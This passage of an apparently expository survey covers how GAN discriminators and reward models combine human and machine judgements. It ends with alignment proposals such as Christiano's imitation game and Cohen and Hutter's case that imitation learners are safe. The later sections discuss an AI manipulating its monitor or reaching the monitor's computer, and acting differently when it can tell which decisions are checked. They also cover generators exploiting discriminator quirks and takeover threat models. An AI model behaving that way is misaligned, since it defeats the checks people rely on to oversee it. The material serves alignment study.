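The success rate, as judged by people, rose from 38.6% after the initial training to 75.4% after the third round. It rose by 19.6 percentage points over the steps that added the three human-labelled batches (about 17,000 examples) and by 17.2 points over those that added the three machine-labelled batches (about 121,000). Each step also included more training, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the data, but they suggest that the discriminator's choices were good enough to learn from.

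Li and colleagues tested the discriminator on removals that people had labelled. Precision is the share of removals accepted by the discriminator that people also accepted, and recall is the share of good removals that the discriminator found. Over the three rounds, precision rose from 0.833 to 0.901 and then to 0.987. Recall rose from 0.528 to 0.565 and then fell to 0.466, so the final version rejected more than half of the good removals. This is a reasonable trade for collecting training data, since rejecting a good removal wastes only computing time.

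These figures can't both hold for the images the discriminator sorted. In the third round it accepted 49,313 of 95,204 removals, or 52%. If 98.7% of those were good, and those good ones were only 46.6% of all the good removals, then the good removals would be 110% of the total, which is impossible. The first two rounds give impossible totals as well. Either the discriminator accepted a larger share of the good removals than it did in the test, or it let through more bad ones.

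### A blind spot that the annotators did not share

Li and colleagues found that the discriminator was biased when they used it to evaluate other object-removal systems. They attribute this to its training data, in which all the failures came from RORem. Other systems can fail in ways that RORem rarely does, and the discriminator had not learned from the labels how to score those failures.

To repair the discriminator, the researchers ran seven competing systems on 600 images and had people label the 4,200 results, of which 3,415 were failures. The annotators could judge these outputs perfectly well once they saw them, so the discriminator's gap came from the first step of the loop, the choice of what to label. A learned model of human judgment can therefore miss failures that the people who trained it would catch, even when its precision on familiar outputs is close to perfect.

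Artificial failures were a poor substitute for real ones. Li and colleagues made 15,000 by blurring or otherwise degrading RORem's outputs, or by leaving the object in place, and added about 19,000 correct removals from an existing dataset. Training on this set slightly lowered the discriminator's accuracy, to 0.669. Training on the 4,200 labelled outputs from other systems raised it to 0.782, and training on both sets raised it to 0.823. Some of the last gain may come from lowering the acceptance threshold to 0.35.

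The repaired discriminator's estimate of a system's success rate came within three percentage points of the rate from human judgments in 10 of 18 comparisons. The largest gap was 7.8 points, for a system called PowerPaint on large images.

The same problem can affect any generator that trains against a frozen model of human judgments. As the generator changes, it becomes in effect a different system from the one whose outputs people labelled, and it may fail in ways that are absent from the model's training data. Labelling new outputs helps only if the sample contains those failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 outputs, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time.

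### Reward models and discriminators trained on human writing

The best-known use of a learned human model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a standard method for training chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides it into three parts: people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the chatbot trains to raise the reward without drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model r gives each answer a number, and training fits these numbers to the formula

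probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 73%. If people preferred B, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

With images, the reward model can pass its gradient directly to the generator, as in Lampinen and colleagues' system. *OneReward* (2025) describes one such method, ReFL, which sends the gradient back through one of the late steps of an image generator. Text consists of separate words, which can't change by small amounts, so chatbots learn from the score alone by reinforcement learning, much as HERO did. The reward model usually stays frozen during this training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), another textbook, notes that developers can also refine the reward model with answers from the updated chatbot and new human feedback, which repeats the relabelling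 step.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, proposed doing without the comparisons. In their method, reinforcement learning with generative adversarial feedback (RLGAF), a discriminator learns to tell answers written by people from answers written by the chatbot, and the chatbot trains to pass as human. The discriminator keeps training on the chatbot's latest answers, so it doesn't go out of date as a frozen reward model does. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) mentions an earlier system, TextGAIL (2021), that also trained a language model by adversarial imitation.

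The evidence for RLGAF is thin. In the main test, three people rated answers to 30 prompts as good, average or bad, and each model's score was its total improvement over the untrained version. On a scale from −60 to +60, the four RLGAF models scored between −1 and +5, and the four RLHF models between −5 and +1. When GPT-4 rated answers to the same prompts, an RLGAF model that had scored +4 with people scored −15. An earlier experiment on film reviews produced eight positive reviews out of ten, but the human-written reviews given to the discriminator were both positive and negative, so it's hard to see how the discriminator could have taught the generator to be positive.

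| Design | Who defines "good" | Frozen while the generator trains | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| User model (Lampinen and colleagues) | Users, through their responses (simulated in the tests) | The user model | The ordinary discriminator, on real and generated images |
| Attribute network (Duan and colleagues) | Whoever chose the real images; raters only describe | The attribute network | The rest of the discriminator, on real and generated images |
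| RORem (Li and colleagues) | Annotators, by yes or no | The discriminator, within a round | The discriminator, on new labels each round |
| RLHF | People who compare answers | Usually the reward model | The reward model, if people compare new answers |
| RLGAF (Zhang and colleagues) | The people who wrote the example answers | Nothing in the judge | The discriminator, on the examples and the latest outputs |

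RORem and RLHF come closest to having human judgement inside the discriminator, because people evaluated the generator's own outputs and the network learned to reproduce their judgements. Fujii and colleagues' HumanGAN goes further by using listeners' answers directly. Lampinen and colleagues' system could accommodate human judgement but contained none. In Duan and colleagues' GAN, people influenced what the discriminator could measure but not which measurements counted as good.

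RLGAF has the weakest claim to learning from human judges, because people only write the example answers and nobody evaluates the chatbot's answers during training. This matters most when the chatbot writes something better than the human examples. A reward model can learn from a person who compares the two and prefers the chatbot's answer, whereas RLGAF's discriminator learns to score that answer lower if it can recognise it as the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and limited the discriminator's training to reduce the risk that it would rely on an irrelevant difference.

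Later work suggests that the risk is real. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained language models against a similar discriminator, which most experiments combined with an automatic check of whether the answer was correct. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generated stories fluctuated widely during training. The discriminator worked better on short summaries of plot, style and tone, so human judgement also entered through the researchers' choice of what to summarise. When the task was to repair faulty programs, training on the discriminator alone taught the model to make small, human-looking edits but did not make more of its repairs correct.

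People can also influence such a discriminator by choosing its examples. In *Iterative training with human rated images to improve GAN generated image aesthetics*, Celebi (2022) had people pick the most pleasing of 6,000 landscapes made by a GAN, then retrained the GAN with the 2,985 chosen pictures as its "real" data. Crowdworkers found the new output more pleasing, but it became less varied when the selection was smaller. In *Fake it till You Make it*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) similarly train an image reward model to tell a few hundred chosen examples from a generator's ordinary output, without human comparisons.

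*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) trains its reward model on a fixed set of human comparisons and, in every round, on new pairs that each contain a human-written answer and the chatbot's latest answer to the same question. This keeps the reward model up to date without further labelling. But the method always treats the human-written answer as the better one, without anyone comparing the two.

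## Rules for combining human and machine verdicts

Fujii and colleagues proposed a human-computer discriminator but gave no formula for it, and nobody appears to have published a training run that uses it. Searches of the preprint server arXiv found only follow-ups that use human judgement alone, including *HumanACGAN* and Ueda and colleagues' HumanDiffusion, but a run may have been published elsewhere.

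There are many rules for merging two verdicts, but we mostly have to work out each rule's effect on a generator from its formula.

Below, D_H(x) is the human score for a sample x and D_M(x) is the machine score. Both run from 0 (certainly defective) to 1 (certainly acceptable). Two hypothetical pictures serve as test cases. The first shows a six-fingered hand, and people score it at 0.2 while the machine scores it at 0.9. The second has a faint error in its fine detail, and people score it at 0.9 while the machine scores it at 0.2.

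### Adding scores or slopes

The simplest rule is a weighted average:

D(x) = w × D_H(x) + (1 − w) × D_M(x)

At any weight, one judge's confident mistake can cancel the other's correct objection. With w = 0.5, both pictures score 0.55 and pass a threshold of 0.5. No single weight rejects both, because rejecting the hand requires a w above 0.57 and rejecting the faint error requires a w below 0.43.

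An average works better as a source of direction, because no threshold is involved:

slope of D = w × (slope of D_H) + (1 − w) × (slope of D_M)

If the machine's score doesn't depend on the number of fingers, its slope in that direction is zero and the gradient there comes entirely from the human term. The formula also needs only the slope of D_H, not its value, so comparisons like HumanGAN's are enough.

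Adding a machine discriminator's score to the human score might fix HumanGAN's tendency to collapse. Suppose the training data contain two vowels equally often, listeners score them 0.9 and 0.8 for acceptability, and the generator now makes only the first. An optimal machine discriminator scores that vowel 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.33 and the missing one 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1. Adding the human scores gives 1.23 and 1.8, so the missing vowel has the higher total. The totals are equal when the first vowel makes up about 60% of the output. This assumes that the machine discriminator stays optimal and that small steps can bring the generator back to the missing vowel.

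The same machine term works against HumanGAN's original purpose, because its slope points back towards the training data and away from voices that people accept but no speaker produced. If the human slope outwards is +0.1 and the machine's is −0.4, equal weights give −0.15 and the generator moves back towards the data. It continues outwards only if the human weight w is above 0.8.

In *Guided evolutionary strategies*, Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2018) describe another use for a gradient that is quick to compute but only partly accurate. Like HumanGAN, their method tries random perturbations, but it makes them vary more along this gradient. On their example problems, this beat both ordinary random search and following the gradient alone. They didn't design the method for human judges, but a machine discriminator could supply the gradient while people compare the perturbed pairs.

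Concentrating the variation along the machine's slope might make human comparisons practical with hundreds of features. It would also make them less likely to reveal a defect in a direction that doesn't affect the machine's verdict. If half the variation in a 513-feature sound lay along the slope, the other half would be spread across the remaining 512 directions.

### One objection or two

A stricter rule rejects a sample if either judge objects. Suppose the machine catches 80% of failures and the person 60%, and that their errors are independent. A failure gets through only if both miss it, so the rule catches 1 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 92% of failures. The rule also rejects more good samples than either judge alone. If the machine wrongly rejects 5% of them and the person 10%, the rule wrongly rejects 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%.

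Rejecting only when both object has the opposite effect. It catches 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of failures and wrongly rejects 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of good samples. For 1,000 samples of which 100 are defective, the expected numbers are:

| Rule | Failures caught, of 100 | Good samples rejected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 80 | 45 |
| Person alone | 60 | 90 |
| Reject if either objects | 92 | 130.5 |
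| Reject only if both object | 48 | 4.5 |

The either-objects rule rejects both test pictures, while the both-object rule accepts them. The both-object rule cannot catch failures that one judge misses, but it does protect unusual samples that only one judge rejects.

Under the either-objects rule, adding the person's verdict to the machine's catches 12 more failures per 1,000 samples and rejects 85.5 more good samples, or about seven good samples per extra failure. If half the samples were defective, it would catch 60 more failures and reject 47.5 more good samples. The rule therefore loses the fewest good samples per extra failure early in training, when most of the generator's output is bad.

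The rise from 80% to 92% does not prove that the person contributed anything a stricter machine could not, since a stricter machine would also catch more failures and raise more false alarms. A fair test would be to tighten the machine's threshold until it also rejected 14.5% of good samples, and then compare the share of failures it caught with the 92%.

Both rules have smooth versions. To accept a sample only if both judges accept it, multiply the scores:

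D = D_H × D_M

slope of D = D_M × (slope of D_H) + D_H × (slope of D_M)

The person gives the six-fingered hand 0.2 and the machine gives it 0.9, so the product is 0.18. The product's slope weights the human slope by 0.9 and the machine slope by 0.2, so most of the push comes from the person, who found the fault. The smooth version of the both-object rule, 1 − (1 − D_H)(1 − D_M), gives the hand 0.92. Its slope weights the human slope by only 0.1 and the machine slope by 0.8, so the person who noticed the extra finger has little influence.

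Since these formulas contain D_H itself, comparisons alone aren't enough. People also have to rate the samples, as they did for HumanDiffusion.

### Routing by machine confidence

Human answers are expensive, so routing uses them only when the machine's confidence is low. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used routing to check the accuracy of sentences written by an AI model. Their machine rater judges each sentence 50 times, and its most common answer becomes its verdict. Its confidence is the share of valid runs that gave that answer. If the confidence is above a chosen threshold, the machine's verdict stands. Otherwise, a majority vote of human raters decides.

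This is a simple form of learning to defer, in which a system learns when to hand a case to a person. Jain and colleagues trace the idea to papers by Madras and colleagues (2018) and by Mozannar and Sontag (2020). Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried several other routers. One fits a separate model to each judge's record, predicts how likely each judge is to be right on a new item, and picks the one with the better chance. Another has a language model read only the question and decide who should answer it.

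Whatever the router, Shi and colleagues' formula for the result is:

hybrid accuracy = machine accuracy + share of items where routing corrects a machine error − share where routing replaces a correct machine verdict with a wrong human one

In an example with 100 failures, the machine catches 80, ten of them with low confidence, and misses 20, five of them with low confidence. The 15 low-confidence cases go to a person who catches 60% of failures, and so catches nine. The machine alone would have caught ten of the 15, so routing lowers the total from 80 to 79. If 12 of the 20 misses had low confidence instead of five, the person would receive 22 cases and catch about 13, and the total would rise to about 83. The either-objects rule would catch 92, but the person would have to look at all 100 failures instead of 22.

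In a test by Jain and colleagues, routing raised accuracy slightly above the machine's, and they give two reasons why it worked. First, the machine's confidence was fairly well calibrated, meaning that the machine was right about as often as its confidence implied. Second, human accuracy fell less than machine accuracy on items where the machine's confidence was low.

Even calibrated confidence can help decide which items to send to people only if it varies from item to item. A machine that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no reason to send one item rather than another. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that even calibrated confidence tracked accuracy too weakly to identify the items where people would outperform the machine.

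This rule works worst on the failures that most need a second judge. If people see only pictures that the machine scores between 0.3 and 0.7, nobody looks at the six-fingered hand. The faint error, which the machine scores at 0.2, stays rejected without a person seeing it. A generator in training could drift towards pictures that the machine confidently misjudges, since the rule doesn't penalise them.

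### Adding log-odds

A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the sample. When two judges err independently, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds, or equivalently adds the logarithms:

combined log-odds = human log-odds + machine log-odds − prior log-odds

The prior is the probability that a sample is good before anyone looks at it. Each judge's score already includes it, so the formula subtracts it once to avoid counting it twice. An even prior has log-odds of zero, so nothing is subtracted. Verdicts of 0.7 and 0.8 then have odds of 2.33 and 4, which multiply to 9.33, a probability of about 0.90. This is higher than their average of 0.75 because two independent favourable opinions are stronger evidence than either alone.

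The prior can greatly change the combined verdict. If 90% of samples are good, the prior odds are 9, and verdicts of 0.7 and 0.8 both count somewhat against a sample because they are below 0.9. The combined odds are 9.33 / 9 = 1.04, a probability of only 0.51.

With an even prior, the six-fingered hand has human odds of 0.25 and machine odds of 9. Their product is 2.25, which gives a combined score of 0.69, so the hand passes. If the machine had scored it at 0.5, its odds would be 1 and the combined score would be the human's 0.2. The rule therefore handles a judge's blind spot well only when that judge gives an uncertain score, because a confident wrong score can outweigh the other judge's correct one.

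Researchers can also fit each judge's weight using items with known answers. Shi and colleagues did this with logistic regression, but it didn't consistently beat picking whichever answer had the higher confidence.

### Letting examples set the rule

In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) built a text discriminator that takes one number from human judges and one from a machine. The optimal discriminator needs only two numbers for each sentence: how often the generator would produce it and how often it occurs in real text.

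A computer can calculate the probability that a language model assigns to a sentence. To estimate how often the sentence appears in real text, twenty crowdworkers rate how typical it is, and their average rating stands in for its frequency. For Reddit comments, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the actual frequency.

Each sentence then becomes a point on a plane, with its human rating on one axis and its log probability, divided by its length, on the other. To classify a sentence, the computer uses the 16 nearest points whose origin is known.

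This divides the work sensibly, since people can tell whether a sentence is typical but not whether the generator produces enough variety. For a news story about an American football team, crowdworkers gave the model's headline and the real one, "NFL's Bills shake up front office," the same average rating of 4.3. Only the model's probabilities separated the two, because the model had assigned the real headline an extremely low probability. For headlines sampled with a setting that favours likely words, adding the probability cut the classifier's error from 46% to 13%.

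Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the extra number never makes the best possible classifier worse, since that classifier could ignore it. The guarantee doesn't fully cover a real classifier fitted to 200 sentences. They used the method only to evaluate language models, not to train them. It couldn't work as it stands with an ordinary GAN, because a GAN's generator produces samples without calculating their probabilities.

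### Correcting machine scores with a human sample

If people check only a small random sample, their answers can still correct the machine's average over everything else. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use this formula:

corrected average = machine's average on unchecked samples − average of (machine score − human score) on checked samples

Suppose the machine's scores for 10,000 clips average 0.80. On another 200 clips of the same kind, the machine's scores average 0.83 and people's average 0.74, so the machine's scores are 0.09 too high on average. The corrected average for the 10,000 clips is 0.80 − 0.09 = 0.71.

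The benefit is precision. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the machine's errors / 200 + variance of the machine's scores / 10,000)

If the standard deviations are 0.2 for the machine's errors, 0.3 for its scores and 0.4 for the human scores, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 0.028, compared with 0.055 for the 200 human scores alone. Without the machine, people would have to check about 770 clips to get the same margin. The machine's scores can be wrong on average, as long as they are off by a fairly steady amount.

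Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is not new. Survey statisticians call it the difference estimator, and methods for missing data use similar corrections. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) applied a closely related method, control variates, to the evaluation of generated text. The reduction in human judgements can be very small. With one automatic metric for news summaries, 100 human judgements gave an estimate about as precise as 106 would have given without the metric.

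When the machine's predictions are poor, the correction adds noise and the result can be less precise than the human sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ, which it chooses from the data. For an average, the estimate becomes

human average on checked samples + λ × (machine's average on unchecked samples − machine's average on checked samples)

In the example this is 0.74 + λ × (0.80 − 0.83), which equals 0.71 when λ is 1 and the human average of 0.74 when λ is 0.

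All these methods treat the human answer as correct. If only the machine detects a faint error, the detection therefore counts as a machine mistake, and the correction removes it. A failure that only people notice lowers the average, but the result doesn't show which unchecked clips are bad. A rare failure may not appear in the checked sample.

For training, subtracting 0.09 from every score would achieve nothing, because a constant doesn't change any slope. The method's general form is more promising. To fit statistical models, Angelopoulos and colleagues correct the machine-based gradient by its average difference from the gradient based on true labels. The equivalent for a generator would be:

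corrected gradient = average machine gradient on many samples + average of (human gradient − machine gradient) on the checked samples

On average, this estimate equals the human gradient, so it would optimize the same objective as HumanGAN and be subject to the same collapse. Whether it would need fewer comparisons depends on how well the two gradients agree and how noisy the human one is.

### Correlated errors

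The 92% in the either-objects example holds only if the person catches the machine's misses as often as any other failure. Out of 100 failures, the machine misses 20 and the person catches 12 of those. But some failures are hard for both people and machines. If the person catches only six of the 20, the rule catches 86%, and if the person catches none, it catches 80%, the same as the machine alone. Similarly, the both-object rule's false alarm rate rises from 0.5% towards 5% if people also reject most of the good samples that the machine wrongly rejects.

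Correlation does more damage to log-odds, because the sum counts shared evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect and calculates its cost for a person who combines an AI signal with her own. The expected loss is

1/T + 2λτ_A / T²

Here τ_A is the precision of the AI's signal, T is the total precision of the AI's signal, the person's signal and the prior, and λ measures the overlap between the two signals. (This λ is unrelated to the one in *PPI++*.) Suppose each signal has a precision of 4 and the prior has a precision of 1, so T is 9. Using either signal alone gives a loss of 1/5 = 0.20. Combining them gives 0.11 if they don't overlap and 0.16 if λ is 0.5. If λ is 1, the loss is 0.21, slightly worse than using one signal alone.

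A rule that takes the correlation into account avoids this harm, but it still gains less than it would from independent judges. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how much less. In their model, each judge has a hidden score for every possible label. A judge is better when the score for the right label stands further above the others relative to the noise. Call this distance h for the human and m for the machine, and let ρ be the correlation between their noise. If the noise has the same size for both, the distance for the best combination is

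r = √((h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²))

For two equal judges this simplifies to h × √(2 / (1 + ρ)). With two possible labels and h = m = 1, each judge alone is right 76% of the time. Together they are right 84% of the time if ρ is 0, 80% if it is 0.4, 78% if it is 0.7, and 76% if it is 1.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated these correlations from 28,997 classifications by 145 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, and from five image-recognition networks that did the same task. The correlation was about 0.4 for human–machine pairs, about 0.7 for pairs of people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for pairs of machines. So combining a person's verdict with a machine's can work better than combining two people's, even if the machine is somewhat less accurate. But when one kind of judge is much more accurate than the other, adding another judge of the better kind helps more.

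When the judges differ in ability, a higher ρ lowers the combined accuracy only until ρ reaches the ratio of the weaker judge's distance to the stronger judge's. With h = 1 and m = 0.5, r falls to exactly 1 at ρ = 0.5, so the machine contributes nothing. Beyond that point r rises again, because the formula can use the weaker judge's score to estimate the noise the judges share and subtract it. Rejection rules and weighted sums with positive weights can't do this.

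*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that Steyvers and colleagues' analysis assumes the model's parameters are known. In practice, researchers have to estimate them. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) adapts the model to people and language models that compare original and altered versions of scientific abstracts, and estimates the correlation ρ from their answers. This estimate could go out of date during adversarial training, because the generator's failures change and the correlation may change with them.

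### Opportunity, risk and the oracle

How much could any choice between the two judges gain? Shi and colleagues answer this with two quantities:

- Opportunity, Ω, is the share of items on which the human is right and the machine is wrong.
- Risk, R, is the share on which the human is wrong and the machine is right.

They then imagine an oracle router, which picks the correct judge whenever at least one is correct. If B is the share of items on which both are right, then

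human accuracy = B + Ω

machine accuracy = B + R

oracle accuracy = B + Ω + R

The better judge has an accuracy of B plus the larger of Ω and R. Subtracting that from the oracle's accuracy leaves the smaller of the two:

oracle's gain over the better judge = min(Ω, R)

If people correct many of the machine's errors and are never wrong when the machine is right, R is zero. Combining the two sets of verdicts then brings no gain, because the people's verdicts alone would do just as well.

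Shi and colleagues measured these shares on 3,957 items from AI safety tasks, such as detecting lies or unsafe plans. The human verdict was the most common answer among three raters, and the machine verdict came from the language model Sonnet. Both verdicts were right on 49.8% of items, only the human verdict on 12.7%, only Sonnet's on 15.5%, and neither on 22.0%. Accuracy was therefore 62.5% for the human verdict, 65.3% for Sonnet and 78.0% for the oracle, a gain of 12.7 points over Sonnet alone.

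Correlated errors shrink this bound directly:

Ω = (human accuracy × machine error rate) − covariance of their errors

R = (machine accuracy × human error rate) − covariance of their errors

If the errors had been independent, Ω would have been 0.625 × 0.347 = 21.7%, but their overlap lowered it by nine percentage points. Pairing Sonnet with a second machine instead of a human would have been worse, because its errors had a correlation of 0.60 with those of another language model, Gemini, compared with 0.41 between human and machine errors.

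A real router has to pick a judge without access to the correct answer. On 28.2% of items, either the people or Sonnet gave the correct verdict, but not both, and Sonnet was correct on 55% of those items. A router therefore has to pick the correct judge on more than 55% of them to improve on Sonnet alone.

Opportunity differs from the share of failures that only people catch because it also includes good samples that the machine wrongly rejects. In the earlier table of 1,000 samples, people would correct the machine on 12 failures and 40.5 good samples. More than three-quarters of the opportunity would come from the good samples, so a large Ω may not mean that the machine misses many failures.

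The bound also applies only to rules that pick one of the two verdicts. A rule that combines graded scores can overrule both judges. If 90% of samples are good and each judge gives a sample a 0.6 probability of being good, both verdicts are favourable, but the combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 / 9 = 0.25, a probability of 0.2. If the sample is in fact bad, the combined score correctly rejects it, while even the oracle router would accept it because it can only choose between two favourable verdicts.

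### Gradient or reward

Some of these rules can give a generator a direction in which to change a sample, while others can give it only a rating of the sample's quality.

| Rule | Failure that only people notice | Failure that only the machine detects | What the generator can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | May pass, but its slope still counts | May pass, but its slope still counts | Gradient, from human comparisons alone |
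| Reject if either objects | Rejected | Rejected | Reward; the smooth version gives a gradient |
| Reject only if both object | Accepted | Accepted | Reward; the smooth version gives a gradient |
| Routing by machine confidence | Rejected only if the machine is unsure | Rejected if the machine is confident | Reward, or the chosen judge's gradient |
| Added log-odds | Depends on the machine's confidence | Depends on the people's confidence | Gradient, if people both rate and compare |
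| Nearest neighbours (Hashimoto and colleagues) | Rejected if the examples separate it | Rejected if the examples separate it | Reward |
| Prediction-powered correction | Lowers the average | Treated as a machine error | Gradient, if people compare altered samples |

A hard accept-or-reject rule has no useful slope, because its output stays the same until a sample crosses the boundary and then jumps. Routing has the same problem at its threshold, even when both judges supply slopes. If the human score for a picture is 0.2 and the machine's is 0.7, a tiny change in machine confidence can switch the result from one score to the other, a jump of 0.5 that neither judge's slope reflects.

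Rewards avoid the difficulty, because the kind of reinforcement learning HERO used needs only a number for each finished sample. Under the either-objects rule, the six-fingered hand would get a reward of 0 and become less likely, but the generator would have to learn by trial and error that the extra finger was the reason. HumanGAN's generator turns each random input into one fixed sound, so researchers would have to add randomness to its output before it could learn this way.

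The alternative is to replace the people with a learned human model, which can supply the human slope in every smooth rule in the table. But the model's errors may be more correlated with the machine discriminator's than the people's were, particularly if the two networks have similar designs and training data. That would reduce Ω and weaken the reason for adding human judgement.

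## Alignment proposals that put people inside the adversarial game

In the systems described so far, people contribute either verdicts or a fixed set of examples. Soon after GANs appeared, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed a different role in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a post hosted on the website Arbital. In his proposal, a person demonstrates a task and keeps changing how they do it until an AI system can copy them. Other alignment writers have proposed related games. Few of these designs have led to experiments, so the case for them is mostly based on argument.

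### Meeting halfway

Christiano wanted to combine two ways of training an AI system. One rewards the system for whatever its user approves of, which seems safe while the system is too weak to fool the user. The other trains the system to imitate people, which requires a capable enough system. Real systems may fall in between, able to manipulate a user but not to imitate one.

In the game, Hugh, a person, performs some task, such as writing an explanation of a given quality. Arthur, an AI system, makes its own attempt, and Eva, another AI system, guesses which attempt is whose. Arthur is the generator, Eva is the machine discriminator, and Hugh takes the place of the training data. Arthur has no information about the task and only tries to pass as Hugh. Hugh tries to pass as Arthur, but must always do the task properly. In an ordinary GAN, the generator tries to match fixed training data.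 Here Hugh also tries to match the generator, which helps when doing the task is much harder than recognising that somebody has done it.

Play continues until one of the players is stuck. Training succeeds if Eva is stuck because she can't tell Arthur from Hugh. Hugh always completes the task and Eva, by assumption, can tell success from failure, so Arthur must be completing it too. Training fails if Hugh can't do the task in any way that looks like Arthur's and Arthur can't imitate Hugh.

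The game can teach only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities, which is narrower than the set of tasks both can do. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, each can cross a room, but the intersection of their abilities includes no way to move. Formally, the intersection includes a task unless Eva can learn to divide the ways of achieving it into two groups, H and A, such that Hugh can't learn any way in A and Arthur can't learn any way in H.

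Suppose a task has four possible methods, and that Hugh can learn methods 1, 2 and 3 while Arthur can learn 3 and 4. Eva can't distinguish the two, because Arthur can use method 3 to pass as Hugh if she puts it in H, and Hugh can use it to pass as Arthur if she puts it in A. But if Hugh can learn only 1 and 2, Eva can put those in H and the other two in A, and training fails. It would succeed if Eva couldn't tell method 2 from method 3. A less perceptive Eva therefore makes more tasks learnable, but leaves more differences between Arthur's work and Hugh's.

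### How Hugh adapts to Eva

A companion post, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, compares the game with Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm. In each round of the algorithm, a classifier learns to separate the expert's behaviour from every strategy the learner has tried, and then the learner looks for a strategy that the classifier classifies as the expert's. Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner can do this as well as the expert can.

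Christiano gives an example where that assumption fails. In a video game, the human player, Hugh, sometimes collects a star, which the AI system, Arthur, can't learn to do. Eva may learn the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. Arthur then trains to collect stars and ends up with very few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score without them. Hugh has to discover Eva's rule and stop collecting stars, so that Eva has to learn a different rule.

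If Eva is a simple linear model, Hugh may be able to read Eva's rule from its coefficients. Otherwise he can play and watch what makes Eva guess "human", or the designers can train Eva to explain its guesses. Christiano suggests AI assistants for differences that are hard to remove by hand, such as the paths a person takes through the game. Hugh could tell a computer-controlled character which points to move to, so that the path between them isn't distinctively human. Or an optimiser could start from Hugh's path and search for a similar one that fools Eva.

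Hugh's job would be easier if Eva committed to a classifier before he chose his demonstration, because he would need to understand only that classifier, not everything Eva might learn. Christiano argues that the order of moves makes no essential difference in a game between two opposing sides, as long as Eva is a clever enough learner to anticipate Hugh's approach.

Playing the full game for every decision would take too much human time, so in deployment Arthur's action usually goes ahead without it. Occasionally, at random or because another system flags a possible error, the action is paused before it takes effect. Hugh studies the situation without seeing Arthur's action, consults Eva and any other assistants, and chooses his own action. Eva then sees both actions and guesses which is which. Eva scores 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur gets the opposite score. If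 Eva is right 80% of the time, Arthur's average score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

Arthur chooses every action as if people were about to check it, so in principle it has the same incentive whether they check one decision in ten or one in a thousand. This works only if Arthur can't tell which decisions people will check. Rare checks also offer little direct protection, since with one random check per thousand decisions, a harmful action has a 99.9% chance of going ahead. Christiano adds that the system could refuse any action that Eva attributes to Arthur, but that protection depends on Eva's judgments.

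Hugh never judges Arthur's work. If Arthur produces the equivalent of a six-fingered hand and Eva doesn't notice, nothing in the game corrects it, even though Hugh would see the problem at once.

### Whether anything optimises for outcomes

Christiano's main argument for safety is that only Hugh chooses actions for their effects on the world, because Arthur's reward depends only on Eva's guess. He thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Hugh would also hardly ever take a catastrophic action, so if Eva can recognise one, it will attribute it to Arthur, which gives Arthur a reason to avoid such actions.

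Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a similar case for systems that learn to predict human actions. They argue that a system that gained total control over humanity and accepted human extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person, because no human has ever gained such control and very few would accept extinction if they had it.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator could still be dangerous, most of which involve a component inside the imitator that pursues its own goal. In one of these, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that good prediction requires decisions about what to pay attention to, and that a component making those decisions in pursuit of accuracy might find that it could do better by taking over the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that every visible effect of the component's choices so far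 has been inside the computation. A model in which those choices affect nothing else fits that experience and is simpler than one in which they also affect the outside world, so the component has no reason to plan for the outside world.

Another of the six comes from Christiano, who considers it possible but not likely. A good predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data and will insert harmful errors at a well-chosen moment. Cohen and Hutter answer that it is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from whatever distribution those beings would be sampling.

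These replies apply only partly to Arthur. A system that predicts recorded human actions can't change the records, but Arthur could influence Eva's guess by manipulating Eva as well as by resembling Hugh. Manipulation is probably a small worry if Arthur produces one output at a time and has no other contact with Eva. It is a larger worry if Arthur can plan over many steps and reach the computer that Eva runs on.

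The AI assistants also complicate the argument, because when an optimiser adjusts Hugh's path until Eva mistakes it for Arthur's, some of the optimisation happens outside Hugh's decisions. The optimiser selects only for fooling Eva, so Hugh has to check that the adjusted path is still something he would choose to do. The payoffs don't reward Arthur for effects on the world beyond Eva's guess, which is an advantage over training for results. This doesn't settle whether Arthur could still acquire other goals in training.

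### An AI that pretends to be human

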